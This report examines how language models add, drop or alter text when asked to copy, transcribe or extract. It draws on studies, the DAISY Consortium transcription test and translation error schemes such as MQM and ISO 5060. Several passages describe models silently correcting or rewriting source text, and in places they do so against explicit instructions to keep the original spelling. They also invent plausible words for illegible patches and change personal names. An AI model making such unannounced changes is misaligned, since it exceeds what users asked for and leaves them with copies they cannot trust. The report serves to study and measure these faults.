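# Measuring unauthorized additions and omissions in AI copying and extraction

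## Copying and extraction by language models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models are best known for writing new text, but people also often use them to reproduce existing text. A clerk has a model type up a scanned page, a programmer has it move a table of constants into code, a lawyer asks for three clauses of a contract word for word, and someone editing a long report asks for a new second paragraph and no other change. Models do much of this well, but they sometimes add, drop or alter material without being asked, and the faulty copy usually looks as tidy as a correct one.

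Measuring unauthorized additions and omissions requires finding them and judging how serious they are. Professional translators have long had methods for both, since they grade additions and omissions in a translation against its source. The central question is whether their error schemes would also work on copies.

### Copy tasks and extraction tasks

The *source* is the text a model is told to copy, transcribe, edit or extract from. The *output* is the text it returns. In a *copy task*, the correct output is the source, either exact or with only stated changes. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, in which the model must return the exact input string, "possibly with minor adaptations to match a required output format". In an *extraction task*, the correct output is a chosen part of the source, unaltered, such as a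 quotation, the items of a list or the values in a form's fields.

Transcribing a scan is the simplest copying task. The model should copy everything printed on the page, including misprints. But Lee, Ak and colleagues found in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) that vision-language models often return "problem" for a printed "prbolem".

Moving data into code is a copy task with a stated change, because the model must add program syntax while keeping the values intact. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave eleven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) lists of 100, 300 or 500 numbers, each with about twenty decimal places, and asked for Python code that assigns every number to its own variable. About 41 percent of the runs with 100 numbers contained the whole list, but none of the 4,400 runs with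 300 or 500 numbers did. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but the researchers' concern applies at any error rate, because a program with a missing constant still runs and its behaviour may not reveal the omission.

Editing a paragraph is also a copying task, because everything outside the requested change should stay the same. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested AI office assistants. In one task, the assistant changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but wrongly dropped the condition that the invoice be compliant. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) reports the opposite fault, adding too much, in code. Given a function with a one-line bug, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version and a one-line fix both pass the same five tests.

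Contract clauses are hard to extract exactly. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this. It gave models part of a contract and asked for certain clauses by their headings, to be returned in a structured data format called JSON with wording, numbering, line breaks and indentation intact. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three frontier models tested, got the answer exactly right 56 percent of the time, although it copied random strings, laid out like cryptographic keys, correctly 99 percent of the time. The contract task also requires the model to find where a clause ends and carry its layout into JSON, and a missing line break counts as a failure just as a missing liability cap does. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 16 to 96 percent on the contract task after training on 658 examples of it, which suggests that much of the original failure came from these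 conventions and less from the wording. The 56 percent score is therefore a poor guide to how often a lawyer would have received a clause with the wrong words in it.

In some tasks, the model chooses which passage to quote. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a short verbatim quotation. Every quotation from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 passed the check for exactness, compared with 69 percent from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The check allowed differences in capitals, minor symbols and ellipses, so it was less strict than the contract test, and short quotations are easier to copy exactly. Still, a perfect score over several hundred claims is good evidence that a strong model can reliably quote a sentence or two when instructed to.

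### An invented leaflet

The real cases come from different tasks and mostly show one fault each. An invented example puts several side by side. A user asks a model to copy a 2,000-word patient leaflet, which contains this passage of 20 words:

> Take 5 mg daily. Do not take with alcohol. Store below 25 degrees. Call the clinc at once if dizzy.

The model returns the rest of the leaflet exactly, and this in place of the passage:

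> Take 50 mg daily. Do take with alcohol. Store below 25 degrees. Call the clinic at once if dizzy. Always drink plenty of water.

The output differs from the source in four ways:

| Change | Source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Altered dose | Take 5 mg daily. | Take 50 mg daily. |
| Dropped "not" | Do not take with alcohol. | Do take with alcohol. |
| Corrected typo | Call the clinc | Call the clinic |
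| Added sentence | (nothing) | Always drink plenty of water. |

The copy leaves 1,997 of the leaflet's 2,000 words unchanged, but a patient who follows it takes ten times the dose and takes it with a drink. The typo correction does not harm that patient, and most readers would welcome it, though an archivist who wants the leaflet as printed would not. The added sentence is hard to spot because it sounds like ordinary good advice, but the publisher never gave that advice, and some patients have to limit their fluids.

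A strong model would rarely make this many errors in twenty words. Changing "Do not take" to "Do take" is especially unlikely, since the correct phrase is also the more common one in English. Correcting "clinc" is the most realistic of the four errors, but models do this inconsistently. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) reports that one model transcribing historical Uruguayan documents corrected the misspelling *avejas* but kept *permamentes*.

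### Token-by-token regeneration

A copy-and-paste command transfers stored characters without changing them. A language model working without tools has to write the text out again in small units called tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one.

At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software then picks the token with the highest score, or draws one at random with the odds weighted by the scores, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to copying. Suppose the source has *L* tokens and the model has already copied *k* of them. The text so far consists of the whole source followed by those *k* copied tokens. If *k* is smaller than *L*, the correct next token is number *k* + 1 of the source. If *k* equals *L*, the correct next token is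 a special one that ends the output. An exact copy therefore requires *L* + 1 correct tokens in a row, and any token in the vocabulary can be chosen at each step. For example, if the source misspells "Call the clinic" as "Call the clinc", the correct continuation after "Call the" is "clinc", even though nearly everything else the model has learned about English favors "clinic".

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score for the correct source token and its score for the highest-scoring alternative. The gap was large for most tokens, but errors clustered where it was close to zero. These near-ties can cause both alterations and omissions. In one case, a model copying a random key wrote a lowercase "p" for a capital "P" but copied every character around it correctly. In another, a model extracting a laboratory procedure from a scientific article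 stopped after the first sentence and omitted the one about the control cells.

The model also has to keep track of its place in the source. Wen and colleagues describe two methods that would do this. A position-based method counts tokens, so to write the 412th token of the copy it fetches the 412th token of the source. A context-based method takes the last few tokens of the copy, finds the same sequence in the source, and writes whatever follows it there. The context-based method is easier for current models to learn, but it fails when the source repeats itself. If a leaflet had both "Do not take with alcohol" and "Do not take with grapefruit juice", a model relying only on the words "Do not take with" could continue from the wrong sentence.

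Wen and colleagues conjecture that real models use a mixture of both methods. The inner workings of small models they trained fit this, and so do their tests of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They built 1,000-token strings by repeating a short block and then corrupting some tokens at random. The more repetition remained, the less often the models copied the string correctly. The tests of Guo and colleagues also fit the conjecture. Frontier models copied strings of up to 3,000 random letters almost flawlessly, but with long runs of a single letter they often wrote too many or stopped too soon. Qwen3.5 sometimes returned nothing when given 300 identical letters.

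Copying 300 repetitions of the letter *b* has little practical use, and ordinary prose is far less repetitive than these strings, but data can come closer. Wen and colleagues also had the models convert lists of readings from simulated physics experiments, some of them periodic, into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial fraction of these conversions too.

Length adds a problem of its own. If each token has a small chance ε of going wrong, independently of the others, then the chance of a perfect copy of *T* tokens is

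(1 − ε)<sup>*T*</sup>.

At about 1.3 tokens a word, the 2,000-word leaflet comes to 2,600 tokens. An error rate of one in 10,000 tokens gives a 77 percent chance of a perfect copy, and a rate of one in 1,000 gives 7 percent. Haque and colleagues, who use this formula, note that their own results fall off faster than any fixed rate would predict. The best model in their test, gpt-oss-120b, reproduced all 100 numbers in every run. A list of 300 is only three times as long, so a fixed error rate that low would have made most of the longer runs perfect too. None was perfect, and the median run contained 73 percent of the numbers. The researchers suspect that a limit on output length, or a tendency to end long repetitive outputs early, explains part of the shortfall. The formula is more useful as a warning about long copies than as a forecast, because errors cluster and a model that stops early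 omits everything after that point.

GPT-5.4 added its 60 new lines because its default way of fixing code was to rewrite the function, not because of slips of this kind. An instruction can shift that default. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average amount of unnecessary change across 50 combinations of model and settings fell by about a third, and slightly more of the repairs worked. An unwanted change can therefore occur because the model loses its place, finds two tokens almost equally likely, or tends to improve what it is given, and it is often impossible to tell which from the output alone. Repairing the model requires knowing the cause, even though measuring the damage does not.

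Tools could in principle reduce copying errors, because a model that can run a search-and-replace command need not regenerate the parts of a file that stay the same. However, a basic set of tools did not improve results in the document-editing tests reported in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026).

### Copying from the prompt and reciting from memory

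In debates about copyright, "copying" by a language model usually means reciting text from its training data rather than from its prompt. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *COPYBENCH* by giving models 200 words from a novel and comparing what they wrote next with the novel's following 50 words. The prompt did not contain those 50 words, so a model that produced them had them stored in its parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 came close to the original wording in 0.2 percent of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so in 10.5 percent.

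A low match score is a good result in that test but a bad one in a copy task, where the whole source is in the prompt and the model is supposed to reproduce it. Memorized text can still interfere with copying. For example, if the source is a famous speech with one word deliberately changed, the model may output the familiar wording it learned in training. This is a copying error like any other, and it can be found by comparing the output with the source, without knowing what was in the training data.

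### A known correct output

An exact copy task has only one correct output, the source text, so a file-comparison program can list all four changes in the leaflet in a fraction of a second without any knowledge of medicine or English. Translations are usually harder to check. A French sentence has many good English translations, so a reviewer needs judgement even to establish that there is an error, and a second reviewer may disagree.

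The program cannot judge how serious each change is. Changing "5" to "50" inserts one character, and so does changing "clinc" to "clinic", so the two changes are the same size by character count. A pass-or-fail test for an exact match is no better, since it fails the leaflet for the typo alone. Translation reviewers have schemes for judging severity, chiefly Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which marks errors by type and severity, and the international standard ISO 5060. The reason to borrow from these schemes is to judge severity, because software can find most of the changes.

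The advantage is more limited when a model chooses its own quotations, because many different outputs are correct, although a program can still check each quotation against the source. Requests can also be ambiguous. A user who asks for "a clean copy of this leaflet" may well want "clinic", so somebody has to decide which differences the request allows before anyone can count the errors.

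## When a change is unauthorized

An *unauthorized change* is a difference between source and output that the *specification* does not allow. The specification is the set of requirements that determine which changes to the source are acceptable. If a model changes "clinc" to "clinic" when copying a text, the copy is wrong for an archivist but fine for most patients, so we can't tell whether the model made an error by comparing the two texts alone. Translators have the same problem, and they also judge each translation against a specification.

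### Stated, implied and obligatory requirements

The final draft of ISO 5060, *Translation services* (2023), defines an error as a failure to meet the project's specifications, which consist of requirements. A requirement is a need or expectation "that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". This wording comes from ISO 9000, a general standard on quality management. According to the notes to that definition, reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Requirement*, a requirement is generally implied when custom or common practice leads the parties to expect it.

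Implied requirements matter a lot in copying because users rarely spell out what they want. Someone who types "copy this leaflet" states one requirement. By custom, a copy also keeps the original's words and numbers, so the user doesn't need to add that the dose should stay at 5 mg. An obligatory requirement could come from outside the conversation, for example if a medicines regulator had approved the leaflet's exact wording.

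Custom is less helpful for deciding whether to correct a typo when copying, because secretaries usually fix the spelling when they retype a letter, while archivists leave it as it is when they transcribe one. ISO 5060 largely avoids such conflicts because its specifications are requirements that the parties have already defined and agreed on. A one-line prompt involves no such agreement, so anyone measuring a model's copying errors has to write the missing specification, preferably before seeing the outputs, since afterwards it is tempting to excuse whatever a favoured model did.

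MQM applies the same principle to omissions. An early version of its error list, *Multidimensional Quality Metric Quality Issue Types* (2013), gives the example of a text explaining that Hungarians put the family name first. If a translator working into Hungarian leaves out the explanation because readers already know it, a reviewer should not count the omission as an error. Similarly, a user who asks for the text of a scanned book without its page numbers has authorized their omission.

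A specification can also require changes. If the user asks for a copy with the spelling corrected, an output that keeps "clinc" fails the specification even though it matches the source. This is an error under ISO's definition, but it is not an unauthorized change, because nothing changed. A program that lists only the differences between the source and the output will miss it.

MQM's definition of accuracy needs rewording before it fits copying. *MQM Terminology*, a working glossary from the web standards body W3C, defines an accurate translation as one that conveys the source's "intended or assumed meaning" without additions, omissions or alterations that the specification does not authorize. A copy that corrects "clinc" to "clinic" passes that test, because the writer meant "clinic". Translators have to work from meaning because nearly all the words change, but an exact copy should be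 judged against the characters in the source, whatever the writer meant.

### Issues and errors

MQM distinguishes an *issue* from an *error*. In the 2013 list, an issue is any potential error that a person or program detects in a text, even if it proves harmless. For example, a program may report that a required term is missing from a translation, and a reviewer may then find that the grammar called for a pronoun there. The missing term is an issue but not an error. W3C uses "issue" more narrowly, for a potential error, typically found by a machine, that no human evaluator has yet examined.

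A file-comparison program that lists the four differences in the leaflet has found four issues. The altered dose, the dropped "not" and the added sentence are errors under almost any specification, but someone has to decide whether "clinic" is one. Confirming issues can take much longer than finding them, especially if the reference text is unreliable.

### The DAISY Consortium study

Most of the problems in the DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* came from the reference text. The consortium, which works on accessible publishing, tested whether a vision-language model could turn PDFs into braille or e-books, as libraries and publishers often have to, without changing the words. The test document was the 317-page final report of the Canadian commission on the April 2020 shootings in Nova Scotia.

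They had Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 convert the PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and lists. For a reference, they exported the PDF's stored text, called its text layer, with Adobe's Acrobat Pro. They kept only paragraphs of at least 100 characters from both versions and left out tables, which different tools may build differently. They then paired each reference paragraph with its counterpart in Gemini's output, which gave 1,404 pairs with about 70,000 words, and compared each pair word by word.

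The raw difference was 3.34 percent, but the researchers traced most of it to errors in the reference text layer. The layer kept the hyphens in about 478 words that the printed page had split across two lines, such as "estab-lished". In about 175 places it had a small letter where the page has a capital V, I or X, as in "COvID" and "SUv", and it had about six other faults, such as words run together. Gemini had read the page correctly in these places. To rule out Acrobat as the cause, the researchers extracted the text again with another program, MuPDF, and found the same wrong letters and joined words.

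Checking the remaining candidates against the page left four changes by Gemini. It corrected "theme" to "them" in "enable theme to provide" and "came" to "come" in "would came back to visit". It also respelled the Mi'kmaq proper noun "Mi'kmag'ki" as "Mi'kmaq'ki" and changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac". The consortium calls such unannounced corrections of the source *silent normalization*, though "Mac" is simply a mistake.

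The published figures do not fully account for the 3.34 percent. That share of 70,000 words is about 2,340 words, but the faults the consortium lists total about 660. Some of the rest were probably false differences caused by imperfect pairing, which the researchers say they discarded, and one split word may count more than once. Still, the conclusion that the reference caused most of the differences depends on the researchers' manual checks, not on the counts they give.

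The faulty text layer also matters outside the experiment, because screen readers read it aloud to blind people. Since it differs from the printed page, the specification has to define which of the two is the source. Gemini made four unauthorized changes if the source is the printed page, but hundreds if it is the text layer. MuPDF extracts the text layer unchanged, so it made none by that second standard.

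Lee and colleagues avoided the problem by working in the opposite order. They altered about 5 percent of the characters in ordinary web text and then produced the page images from it, so they knew exactly what was on every page. But these computer-made pages have none of the stains, skewed lines and handwriting of real scans.

#### A verbatim prompt

Gemini's first prompt had detailed rules for footnotes, tables and figures but did not ask for verbatim text. The researchers added a rule to transcribe character for character and leave even obvious mistakes alone, then ran the conversion five times. One run had no changes, three had one each and one had two. The change involving "Mac" did not recur. The most common correction was "came" to "come", which appeared in two runs.

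The instruction probably helped, but the first prompt had only one run for comparison, and the later runs differed from one another. The consortium also concludes that no names or places were altered in any of the five runs, but its own list includes changes to two Mi'kmaq proper nouns. "Mi'kmag'ki" became "Mi'kmaw'ki" in one run, and "We'kopekwitk" became "We'rekopekwitk" in another, where the inserted "re" does not tidy the text.

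#### The other tools

The consortium reports nine sets of results, including one for Acrobat and two for Gemini. For the other tools, the researchers compared each suspect word with the readings of the programs that give the same output every time. If those readings agreed with each other but differed from the converted text, the researchers counted a deviation and confirmed it on the page. This check is sensible because MuPDF reads the stored text and ABBYY FineReader reads the page image, so the two are unlikely to make the same mistake.

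| Tool | How it works | Runs | Confirmed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuPDF | Extracts the text layer | 1 | None of its own, but it repeats the layer's faults |
| ABBYY FineReader 14 | Traditional character recognition | 1 per language setting | 7 with English only, all in accented or non-English letters; 1 with French added |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, first prompt | Vision-language model | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, verbatim prompt | Vision-language model | 5 | 0 to 2 per run |
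| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | Small vision-language model | 5 | About 8 to 12 per run, including "11:30" to ":30" and "disserved" to "dissolved" |
| Marker | Chain of neural networks | 7 | The same 7 rewrites in every run, including "denturist" to "dentist", plus misread letters in some runs |
| Mistral OCR | Language-model service | 5 | "Portapique" to "Portuguese" 3 to 5 times per run, "Commr." to "Comm." 3 times, "theme" to "them" |
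| Equalify Reflow | Text extraction, then page-by-page editing by Claude | 5 | About 260 double quotation marks made single, "theme" to "them", and up to 3 paraphrases per run |

The totals are a poor measure of harm. Equalify Reflow made by far the most changes, but nearly all of them were to quotation marks. Mistral OCR made fewer than ten per run, but it repeatedly substituted a nationality for the name of the community where the shootings began.

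Marker rewrote the same seven words in every run, at all three of its price levels, so running it again would not have exposed the problem. Equalify Reflow's paraphrases changed from run to run. It turned "Highway 4" into "Highway 2" only in the first run, so a single test could have missed that error. In another run, it changed "reading about the shootings" to "hearing about the shootings".

### Omissions the comparison could not detect

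The DAISY comparison is good at finding a changed word inside a paragraph, but it can barely detect larger losses. If Gemini had dropped an entire paragraph, the reference paragraph would have had no match, and the word-by-word comparison would have skipped it. The comparison would also have skipped a paragraph that Gemini invented. The consortium doesn't report how many paragraphs were unmatched on either side, so its results cannot rule out either fault.

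The 100-character minimum removes page numbers and running headers, as the researchers intended, but it also removes headings, captions, short list items and brief footnotes. The 20-word passage from the invented leaflet is 99 characters long, so if it had been its own paragraph, it would have been excluded and the tenfold dose would have gone unnoticed. Excluding tables matters for similar reasons, since reports often put their figures in tables and a wrong digit is harder to spot than a wrong word.

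The Uruguayan archive study, *When Low CER is Not Enough*, describes vision-language models that skipped large parts of a page, at the beginning, middle or end. Others began a page correctly and then kept repeating the same few tokens, often where the page had long rows of dots. Those pages were poor microfilm scans, far harder to read than a modern PDF, so these failures are not evidence that Gemini dropped anything from the Canadian report. They are a reason for a test of copying to check for lost passages.

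Fixing this takes little work. After pairing the paragraphs, a researcher can list the unmatched ones in the source and the output, count their words, and check them against the page. Short paragraphs and tables need a separate comparison. Lee and colleagues also left failed outputs, such as refusals and endless repetition, out of their error rates, but they published the number of failures. One small model, Gemma 4 E2B, failed on 444 of 1,500 Chinese page images, which readers could not have learned from its error rate alone.

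### Typos, hyphens, headers and names

Distributed Proofreaders, a volunteer group that prepares old books for the free digital library Project Gutenberg, has written common rules for copying because different volunteers proofread different pages of the same book. The first rule in its *Proofreading Guidelines* is "Don't change what the author wrote!" Its *Beginning Proofreaders' FAQs* extends this to outdated spelling, clumsy wording and even errors of fact. The other rules in the guidelines are mostly about exceptions, and a project manager can override any of them for a particular book.

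**Source typos.** Volunteers keep an author's odd spellings and follow a separate procedure for obvious misprints. The guidelines authorize one small addition. Volunteers should insert the opening quotation mark that some publishers left out when a chapter began with speech, but they may not add a missing closing quotation mark.

**Line-end hyphens.** The volunteers' rules and Gemini's verbatim prompt both call for rejoining a word that the printer split across two lines. The hyphen is part of the layout, so "estab-" followed by "lished" should be copied as "established". The rule takes judgement because some hyphens are part of the word. "Well-meaning" keeps its hyphen wherever the line breaks, and old books often print "to-day". A volunteer who can't tell whether the author used a hyphen types "to-\*day" to flag the word for a later editor, who can look at the whole book. A model could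 mark doubtful cases the same way.

**Running headers** are the titles and page numbers that repeat at the edge of each page. Both specifications require their removal because they would interrupt the text of an e-book. But a lawyer who must cite a page needs the numbers, so removing them is unauthorized unless the specification provides for it. A tool can also mistake a chapter heading for a running header. According to the guidelines for volunteers, a chapter heading usually starts further down the page and has no page number on its line.

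Volunteers replace curly quotation marks with straight ones but may not turn double marks into single ones. By that rule, all 260 of Equalify Reflow's conversions were unauthorized. The consortium notes that some users would regard them as cosmetic. They could be serious in program code, because some languages treat single and double marks differently.

**Spelling variants.** In its fast mode, Marker changed the British "decentring" to the American "decentering", and Equalify Reflow once changed "comradery" to "camaraderie". Dictionaries accept all four spellings, so these changes don't correct errors, and only a house style could justify them.

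A general dictionary can't show how a person spells their name. Marker changed a woman's name from "Michaella" to "Michaela" in every run. "Michaela" is the more common spelling, but that is no reason to think she uses it. *When Low CER is Not Enough* reports that the Uruguayan models went further, replacing some people's names with those of other people and adding names to lists, sometimes where the scan was clearly legible. The documents come from the archive of a military dictatorship, and historians and human-rights investigators use them to identify victims. An extra name in such a list could put a person in a police file where they never appeared.

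### "Extract all text"

Lee and colleagues gave general-purpose models the prompt "Extract all text from this document image", followed by a request for nothing but the text. They deliberately left out any instructions about misspelled words to see what the models would do by default, then counted each corrected word as an error.

Custom partly supports reading a request to extract text from an image as a request for exact transcription. Character-recognition software has traditionally transcribed the characters it sees, and people in that field would expect a model to do the same. But a member of the public who photographs a notice and types the same request may only want to understand the notice. Because the request is ambiguous, a correction made under it is weaker evidence of disobedience than the same correction made under an explicit ban.

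The researchers also warned two small Qwen models that the page might contain typos or scrambled words and told them not to correct anything. The extra errors caused by the altered words fell by roughly 30 to 50 percent. However, both models made more errors on clean pages, which reduces the benefit. On pages with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B's word errors fell by around a quarter, from about 2.3 per hundred words to about 1.7.

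This suggests that the models made some of their changes because they had no instructions against them, and would have made others anyway. The error rate also includes ordinary misreadings, so it doesn't show how many changes of either kind were corrections. The Uruguayan study provides clearer cases of unauthorized changes, because they violated direct instructions in the prompt to keep the original spelling and mark unreadable text as illegible. Qwen 3.6 still corrected "avejas", and most of the vision-language models shown one unreadable patch invented plausible words for it.

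### The status of helpful corrections

Helpful corrections should count as errors mainly because models make harmful changes in the same way. Four of Marker's seven constant rewrites fixed typos, such as "theme" for "them". Another changed "denturist" (someone who makes and fits dentures) to "dentist", a different occupation. The output marks neither kind of change, so readers have no way to notice the harmful ones.

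Another reason to copy faithfully is that users can correct errors later, but they can't recover the original typos from a silently corrected copy. They sometimes need those typos. A historian may use them to identify a typist, or a lawyer may need to quote a contract exactly as the parties signed it.

One argument against counting spelling corrections as unauthorized is that many people who ask for a copy would be glad to have them. According to the ISO 9000 notes in the European Union Agency for Railways glossary, high customer satisfaction can depend on meeting an expectation that is not stated, generally implied or obligatory. Correction can also be the whole task. *Vision Language Models Are Not (Yet) Spelling Correctors* (Liang and Zhang, 2025) tested models on real images containing misspelled Chinese and English, and found that they performed well below humans, particularly at making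 the correction. Changing "prbolem" to "problem" counts as a success on that test but as a failure on the one by Lee and colleagues.

A second objection is that strict counting treats the "clinic" change as seriously as the tenfold dose. This is an objection to weighting all errors equally, which translation evaluation schemes already avoid by letting an evaluator flag a harmless change as neutral, with no penalty.

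Users who want corrections should be able to authorize them. Their wishes are a weaker reason for a model to correct text silently when nobody has asked, because the model cannot identify which users want this and sometimes changes text that was right. For copy tasks, it is better to treat every unrequested correction as unauthorized by default and to record separately how much harm it did.

Under that default, if a leaflet misprints "clinic" as "clinc" and the user says "copy this leaflet exactly", correcting the word is an unauthorized change, though it does no practical harm to a patient. The same is true of a plain "copy this leaflet", but less certainly, since custom is divided. If the user asks for the spelling to be fixed, leaving "clinc" is an error. "A clean copy of this leaflet" could mean either a tidy layout or a text free of mistakes, and an evaluator who hasn't decided beforehand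 which it means should leave the word out of the error count. The model can accommodate both meanings by keeping "clinc" and adding a note, outside the copy, that it looks like a misprint for "clinic".

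## Additions, omissions and substitutions in translation error schemes

Once a specification defines which differences are errors, an evaluator has to sort them into types. Translation companies first did this with fixed checklists. SAE J2450, which the Society of Automotive Engineers wrote for translated service manuals, has seven categories. One is omission, but additions have no category of their own and go under "miscellaneous". The Localization Industry Standards Association's QA Model, from the 1990s, also covered the physical product, with checks such as "book-building sequence".

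Companies often modified that model to fit their own work. According to *The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Framework*, MQM drew more heavily on the model than on any other tool. MQM's designers replaced the single checklist with a catalogue from which each user picks. Lommel, Burchardt and colleagues (2018), in *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Issue Types*, define more than 100 types and advise evaluators to check as few as their purpose allows. ISO 5060, published in February 2024, aims for "minimum complexity". According to Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality*, it has seven main categories, harmonized with the top level of MQM.

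### The seven dimensions

W3C's *MQM Top Level (October 2020)* lists MQM's seven top-level categories, called dimensions, with revisions from the group that was drafting ISO 5060. The examples below come mostly from the 2018 catalogue.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Terms that the field or the client expects | "E-mail" in a French text whose guidelines require "courriel" |
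| Accuracy | Agreement between the translation and its source | A missing paragraph |
| Linguistic conventions (formerly fluency) | Spelling, grammar, punctuation | "They was expecting a report" |
| Style | Register and house style | A solemn translation of a humorous advertisement |
| Design | Layout, formatting, markup | A book title without its italics |
| Locale convention | Local formats for dates, numbers and addresses | Fahrenheit temperatures in a text for France |
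| Audience appropriateness (formerly verity) | Suitability for the intended readers | A Swedish advertisement for an offer open only in Germany |

Additions and omissions are classed as accuracy errors in MQM. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) stresses that accuracy in MQM means correspondence with the source, not factual correctness. Copying needs the same rule. If a leaflet wrongly gives a medicine's maximum storage temperature as 25 degrees instead of 15, an accurate copy keeps the 25.

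The 2018 catalogue defines the three main accuracy errors in one sentence each:

- **Addition:** "The target text includes text not present in the source."
- **Omission:** "Content is missing from the translation that is present in the source."
- **Mistranslation:** "The target content does not accurately represent the source content."

The first definition refers to text and the second to content. A translator can't take "text" literally, since nearly all the words change. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) quotes a version that uses "content" in both. For copying, the literal reading of "text" works well, and a program can apply it.

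*ACES*, a set of test cases for programs that score translations, uses one method to create both additions and omissions. Its designers removed a phrase from a sentence, such as "to interesting cities on the Danube", and had a model translate both the full and the shortened sentence. The shorter translation contains an omission if the full sentence is the source, and the longer translation contains an addition if the shortened sentence is the source. An evaluator with two candidate sources, such as the printed page and the text layer of the Canadian report, therefore has to choose one before labeling a difference as an addition or an omission.

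### The types in a single language

The categories of addition and omission apply to copying almost unchanged. Mistranslation needs a new name, and "substitution" better describes wrong content that appears in a copy where the right content should be. Substitutions are also easier to detect than mistranslations. The 2018 catalogue marks additions and omissions as errors that a program may be able to find and mistranslations as errors that it may not, whereas a program can find additions, omissions and substitutions in a copy.

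Some subtypes of mistranslation remain useful for labelling what a substitution affected. The catalogue has one for numbers, with the example of a part that is 124 mm long in the source and 135 mm in the translation. Another covers dates and times, such as "4:40 PM" rendered as 04:40, and a third covers names and places. Other subtypes don't apply to copying. False friends, which are foreign words that mislead because they resemble familiar ones, are a hazard only between languages, and "overly literal" can't be a fault in a copy.

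**Over-translation** means the translation is more specific than the source, for instance when a translator renders "boy" with a word for young boys. An error scheme for copying doesn't need this category, because changing "boy" to "toddler" is a substitution and changing it to "small boy" is an addition. It doesn't need **under-translation** either, which means the translation is less specific than the source.

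**Untranslated** text is an error in a translation but is expected in a copy. The catalogue also lists the reverse error, text that "should not have been translated", such as when a Japanese translation writes the company name "Apple Computers" in Japanese characters. In a copy task, no word should be translated, so a model that copies an English contract and turns its Latin phrases into English makes this error even if the English is correct.

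Terminology errors have to be judged differently in copying than in translation. The catalogue describes a manual that calls one component the "brake release lever", the "brake disengagement lever", the "manual brake release" and the "manual disengagement release". A technical translator should use one name throughout, but a copyist should keep all four. A model that reduces them to one has made three substitutions, although a terminology check would rate its output higher than a faithful copy.

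Evaluators judge **linguistic conventions** without looking at the source, so this dimension penalizes faithful copying and misses unauthorized corrections. If the source contains "clinc", a copy that keeps it is marked as having a spelling error, while one that changes it to "clinic" is not. A misspelling in the output is still a reason to check whether the source has it too. **Style** has the same problem, since a model that smooths an awkward sentence improves the style but makes the copy less accurate.

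**Design** applies to copying better than might be expected. The catalogue defines "added markup" and "missing markup" by comparison with the source, which is how a copy should be judged. These errors matter when the specification includes layout, as in the contract test that counted a missing line break as a failure. The catalogue also has an error type for suspicious differences in length, such as a 253-character English sentence whose German translation has 51 characters. A difference in length is a stronger warning in a copy, which should be exactly as long as its source, but additions and omissions can cancel out. If a model drops one five-word sentence and invents another, the word count stays the same.

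**Locale conventions** no longer apply as a standard when the task is copying. The catalogue lists as an error an English text with the date "2012-06-07" where readers would expect "06/07/2012". In a copy, changing the first form to the second would be an error. It may also be harmful, since many readers outside the United States would read the second form as 6 July. If the user asks for a particular date format, as people often do when extracting data into a spreadsheet, the format is a stated requirement, so the specification covers it and no separate dimension is needed.

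**Audience appropriateness** does not apply to copying either. The catalogue recommends swapping left and right when adapting a British car manual for American readers, but a copy of the manual should keep them as they are. The dimension also covers gaps in the source, such as a missing step in a repair procedure, and these should remain in a copy.

### Missing types

MQM has no suitable category for four faults that are common or important in copying.

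*Duplication* means repeating text that the source has only once. The 2018 catalogue lists it as a fluency error, with examples such as "The man the man whom she saw", but it isn't in the 2020 list. A copying scheme shouldn't class it as a fluency error, because the source may contain repetition that the copy has to keep, such as a song's refrain. Taken literally, MQM's definition of addition doesn't cover duplication, because the repeated text *is* present in the source. The definition has to count occurrences, so that text appearing more often in the output than in the source is an addition. By the same rule, a model that copies 280 of 300 identical letters has omitted 20.

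*Reordering* keeps every word but moves some of them. The 2018 catalogue lists "word order" as a grammatical fault, but swapping two steps of a procedure can leave the grammar intact. Amrhein and colleagues had to add a class for ordering mismatches when they built their test cases from MQM. Many file-comparison programs report a moved paragraph as an omission in one place and an addition in another, which exaggerates the damage if the order doesn't matter and hides the kind of error if it does.

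*Truncation* appears in MQM under design, next to text expansion, because a translation can be too long for its button or box. Language models truncate by ending their output early. This is an omission, but it deserves its own label because a reader may notice it more easily than a sentence missing from the middle.

*Silent normalization* has no equivalent in MQM. A translator who translates a misprinted word as the author intended has normally done the job well.

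| MQM type | What becomes of it in a copy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Survives | A new sentence about drinking water |
| Omission | Survives | A missing paragraph |
| Mistranslation | Becomes substitution | "Highway 4" to "Highway 2" |
| Number, date, name | Survive as labels for the content affected | "5 mg" to "50 mg" |
| False friend, overly literal | Lose their meaning | None |
| Over- and under-translation | Become substitution, addition or omission | "boy" to "toddler" |
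| Untranslated | Loses its meaning | None |
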